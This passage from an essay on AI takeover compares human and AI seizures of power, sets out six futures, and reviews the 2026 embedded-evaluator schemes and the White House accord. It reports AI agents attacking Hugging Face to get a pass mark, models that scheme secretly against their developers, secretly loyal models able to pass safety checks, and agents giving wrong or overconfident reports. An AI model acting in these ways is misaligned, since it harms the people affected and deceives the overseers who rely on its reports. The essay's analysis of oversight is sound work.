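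The weakest part of Davidson's case is the inference from today's polite assistants to a future system that has just taken over the world. He acknowledges that developers may come to train AI mostly on automated tasks, which reward finishing the job and avoiding anything unnecessary. A system with those habits might use the world's resources for something of no value to anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a pass mark, which fits this worry better than it fits kindness or cruelty.

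Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give another reason for doubt. Language models learn from the whole written record of how people treat one another, including unequal treaties, debt traps and blackmail. They cooperate in ordinary situations because people mostly do. When the stakes are high and one side has far more power, coercion may become the likelier pattern, and training for politeness makes it less prominent without removing it. A system that has seized power is in just such a situation. The argument is theoretical, but it means that good manners in a chat window tell us little about how a model would govern. (Sornette and colleagues are themselves more worried about AI amplifying human power than about hostile machines.)

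Others disagree with Davidson's conclusion. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people there had already considered the question and decided that human takeover was probably better in expectation.

There is also a strong argument that humanity is more likely to survive under a human dictator than under a misaligned system. The dictator needs the same air as everyone else and probably wants some company, so he has less reason to let humanity die out. His rule can also end when he dies. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until his death in 1975, and Spaniards voted in a free election in 1977. Machines might carry out a dead ruler's wishes for centuries, or medicine might keep him alive, but people who survive have at least some chance of getting free. This makes the human dictator preferable for anyone who cares most about whether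 a disaster can be undone, though Davidson has the better case for anyone who cares most about cruelty.

The comparison could also give someone an excuse to seize power first, if he believes that AI is about to take over and that a human ruler would be better. But he has no way to show that his coup would prevent an AI takeover, rather than replace a future in which neither humans nor AI seized power.

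### Six futures

The table describes six simplified futures in which machines are far more capable than people. A real country could combine several of them.

| Future | Who decides | Whose judgement counts | Who benefits | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned system seizes power | The system | The system's | Perhaps nobody; people only by luck | Almost certainly not |
| A few people seize power with obedient AI | Those people | Theirs, if they still exercise it | The rulers and their favourites | Perhaps, if the rulers quarrel or die |
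| A benevolent guardian rules | The guardian | People judge freely, but the guardian's view prevails | Everyone | No |
| Everyone lets an assistant decide | People officially, the assistant in practice | The assistant's | Its users, and the company that owns it | Yes, while enough people can judge without it |
| Owners hold most income under working elections | Voters on laws and taxes, owners on investment | Voters' and owners' | Mainly the owners, though others may also grow richer | Yes, if governments still need to listen to voters |
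| Humans and machines share institutions | Both, under common rules | Both | Whoever the rules favour | Only with the machines' agreement |

Some of these futures would look alike to the people living in them. If a dictator appears on screen every evening, his subjects can't tell whether he commands the machines or only reads out what they have written, and he might not be sure either.

Other risks could turn into one another without anybody noticing. If everyone lets the same assistant decide, whoever can change the assistant can govern the country. An owner who did this wouldn't need soldiers, because people would accept advice that favoured him as readily as they had accepted good advice. Even a perfect adviser is only as safe as the procedure for updating it. Changes that favour the owner would be easier to detect if several assistants competed, as long as some users still compared them.

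Sharing institutions with machines raises a problem that human societies have never had, because machines can copy themselves. If every digital mind has a vote, one that makes a million copies of itself overnight can outvote a city. A fixed number of seats for each side would prevent this, but humans would then need some way to defend their half of the seats against machines that are much better at drafting the rules. The arrangement respects machines' interests, if they have any, and gives humans more than the guardian would. It is also very hard to end, because machines with rights would have a fair complaint if humans voted them out.

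### One developer or many

Measures against one of these dangers can make another more likely. Changing the number of organisations that can build the most capable AI is the clearest example. A single project with no rivals could test slowly, guard its models against theft and stop when something went wrong, but its leaders would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. If many organisations had equally good AI, each could resist a plot by another, but any one of them could cause an accident.

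Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system. With twenty developers that fail independently, the chance that at least one loses control is about 18 per cent per year. Suppose also that each developer's head has a 1 per cent chance per year of attempting a coup. Attempts are also more common with twenty developers, but each is less likely to succeed because the other nineteen can resist, whereas there may be nobody able to stop a coup by the head of a sole developer.

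These figures hold only if the risk from each developer stays the same, which it probably wouldn't. Twenty developers in a race might each take more risks than one developer without rivals. But a monopoly can also become careless, because it has no competitor to expose its failures and staff who complain have no other employer to go to.

In Mint, Basu uses nuclear weapons to argue for spreading a dangerous technology. He points out that the only time anyone used atomic bombs in war, the United States had a monopoly on them, and that restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and a few other countries had the bomb. This is a fair warning about monopoly, but it is one case. The monopoly lasted only four years, and the world later came close to nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The bomb also spread to only a handful of governments, whereas anyone with suitable computers can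 run an AI model that its developer has made public. The comparison supports having several careful developers more than having thousands.

Limiting the number of developers doesn't require giving one person control of them. Nick Bostrom calls a world with a single highest decision-making body a "singleton", which could be a democracy or a tyranny. An international project could require officials from different countries to approve any major use of its models, much as some missile crews need two people to launch. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing access to the best systems among several independent bodies, checking models for secret loyalties, and buying AI for critical government functions from more than one supplier. Under these rules, a president might control the army's drones while the courts and parliament used systems he couldn't alter.

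Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI projects to have firm rules against misuse, including one that would make models refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. This would restore part of the check that the commandos provided in 1991, but it conflicts with a standard defence against loss of control, which is to build AI that accepts correction. A system that decides for itself which presidential orders are legitimate is making a major political judgement that could be wrong.

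Developers can reduce the conflict by distinguishing refusal from resistance. A model could refuse to plan a coup and still let people shut it down or retrain it. But a plotter who can retrain the model can remove its refusal, so the distinction only helps if no plotter can retrain the model alone. The people who have to approve changes are therefore as important to preventing a coup as the model.

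Secrecy causes a similar problem. If a company hides how its models work, thieves and hostile governments will find them harder to copy, but it will also be harder for outsiders to check whom the models serve. Governments can also detect dangerous uses of AI by monitoring what people do with it, but an official could use the same records to find his opponents.

### What the measures of 2026 address

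In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By 15 October a team from METR had started work, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague. The evaluators can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to black out passages in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

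OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

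Access is narrower than at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the team members and can choose which of its staff they speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of groups and OpenAI's decision to run it voluntarily. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

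Both schemes mainly address loss of control. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out how to assess the risk from scheming, meaning that a model secretly works against its developer in pursuit of goals nobody intended. At OpenAI, Apollo will check four claims:

- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- No model has tried it during internal use.
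- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

A model secretly loyal to the head of its own company could pass all four checks, because it would be doing what a developer intended. Evaluators who can read training data and records of internal use could look for secret loyalties too, if asked. They could also check whether any one person can retrain a model or use it without leaving a record. The limits on access would matter more in such an investigation, because a company worried about its models has good reason to help evaluators, while an executive planning a coup would carefully choose which employees the evaluators met.

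Money can also weaken evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

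The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is broader but vaguer. It takes up one page and is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls track whether models behave as intended in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't.
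2. An internal team verifies that the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure that the company acts on them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies and the government agreed on a timetable on 3 December. The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then.

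The accord addresses loss of control and outsiders using AI to make weapons. Its board committee could do a little about concentration of power, since directors can dismiss a chief executive, but only if the audits cover how that executive uses the models. None of the four layers limits what a government may do with AI, although a head of state is among the people most able to carry out the kind of coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe.

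The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of leading AI companies is less directly about concentration of power, since the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. Strict rules can have that effect, because a firm with thousands of staff can afford audits that would ruin a small one. Loosening them would let in more competitors but would probably also lead to more accidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, by contrast, is about loss of control. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents of this kind.

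None of these measures directly addresses delegation, the erosion of judgement or the gap between owners and everyone else. The government's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027. It could take up these subjects, but Baker Botts describes its task as considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

The evaluators' work shows how hard delegation is to avoid. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had 70,000 messages to review, far too many to read themselves. Mother Jones quotes their admission that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt, one of the three, complained that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident. The usual argument is that people hand decisions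 to machines because the machines decide better, but these researchers did so because they had too much to read.
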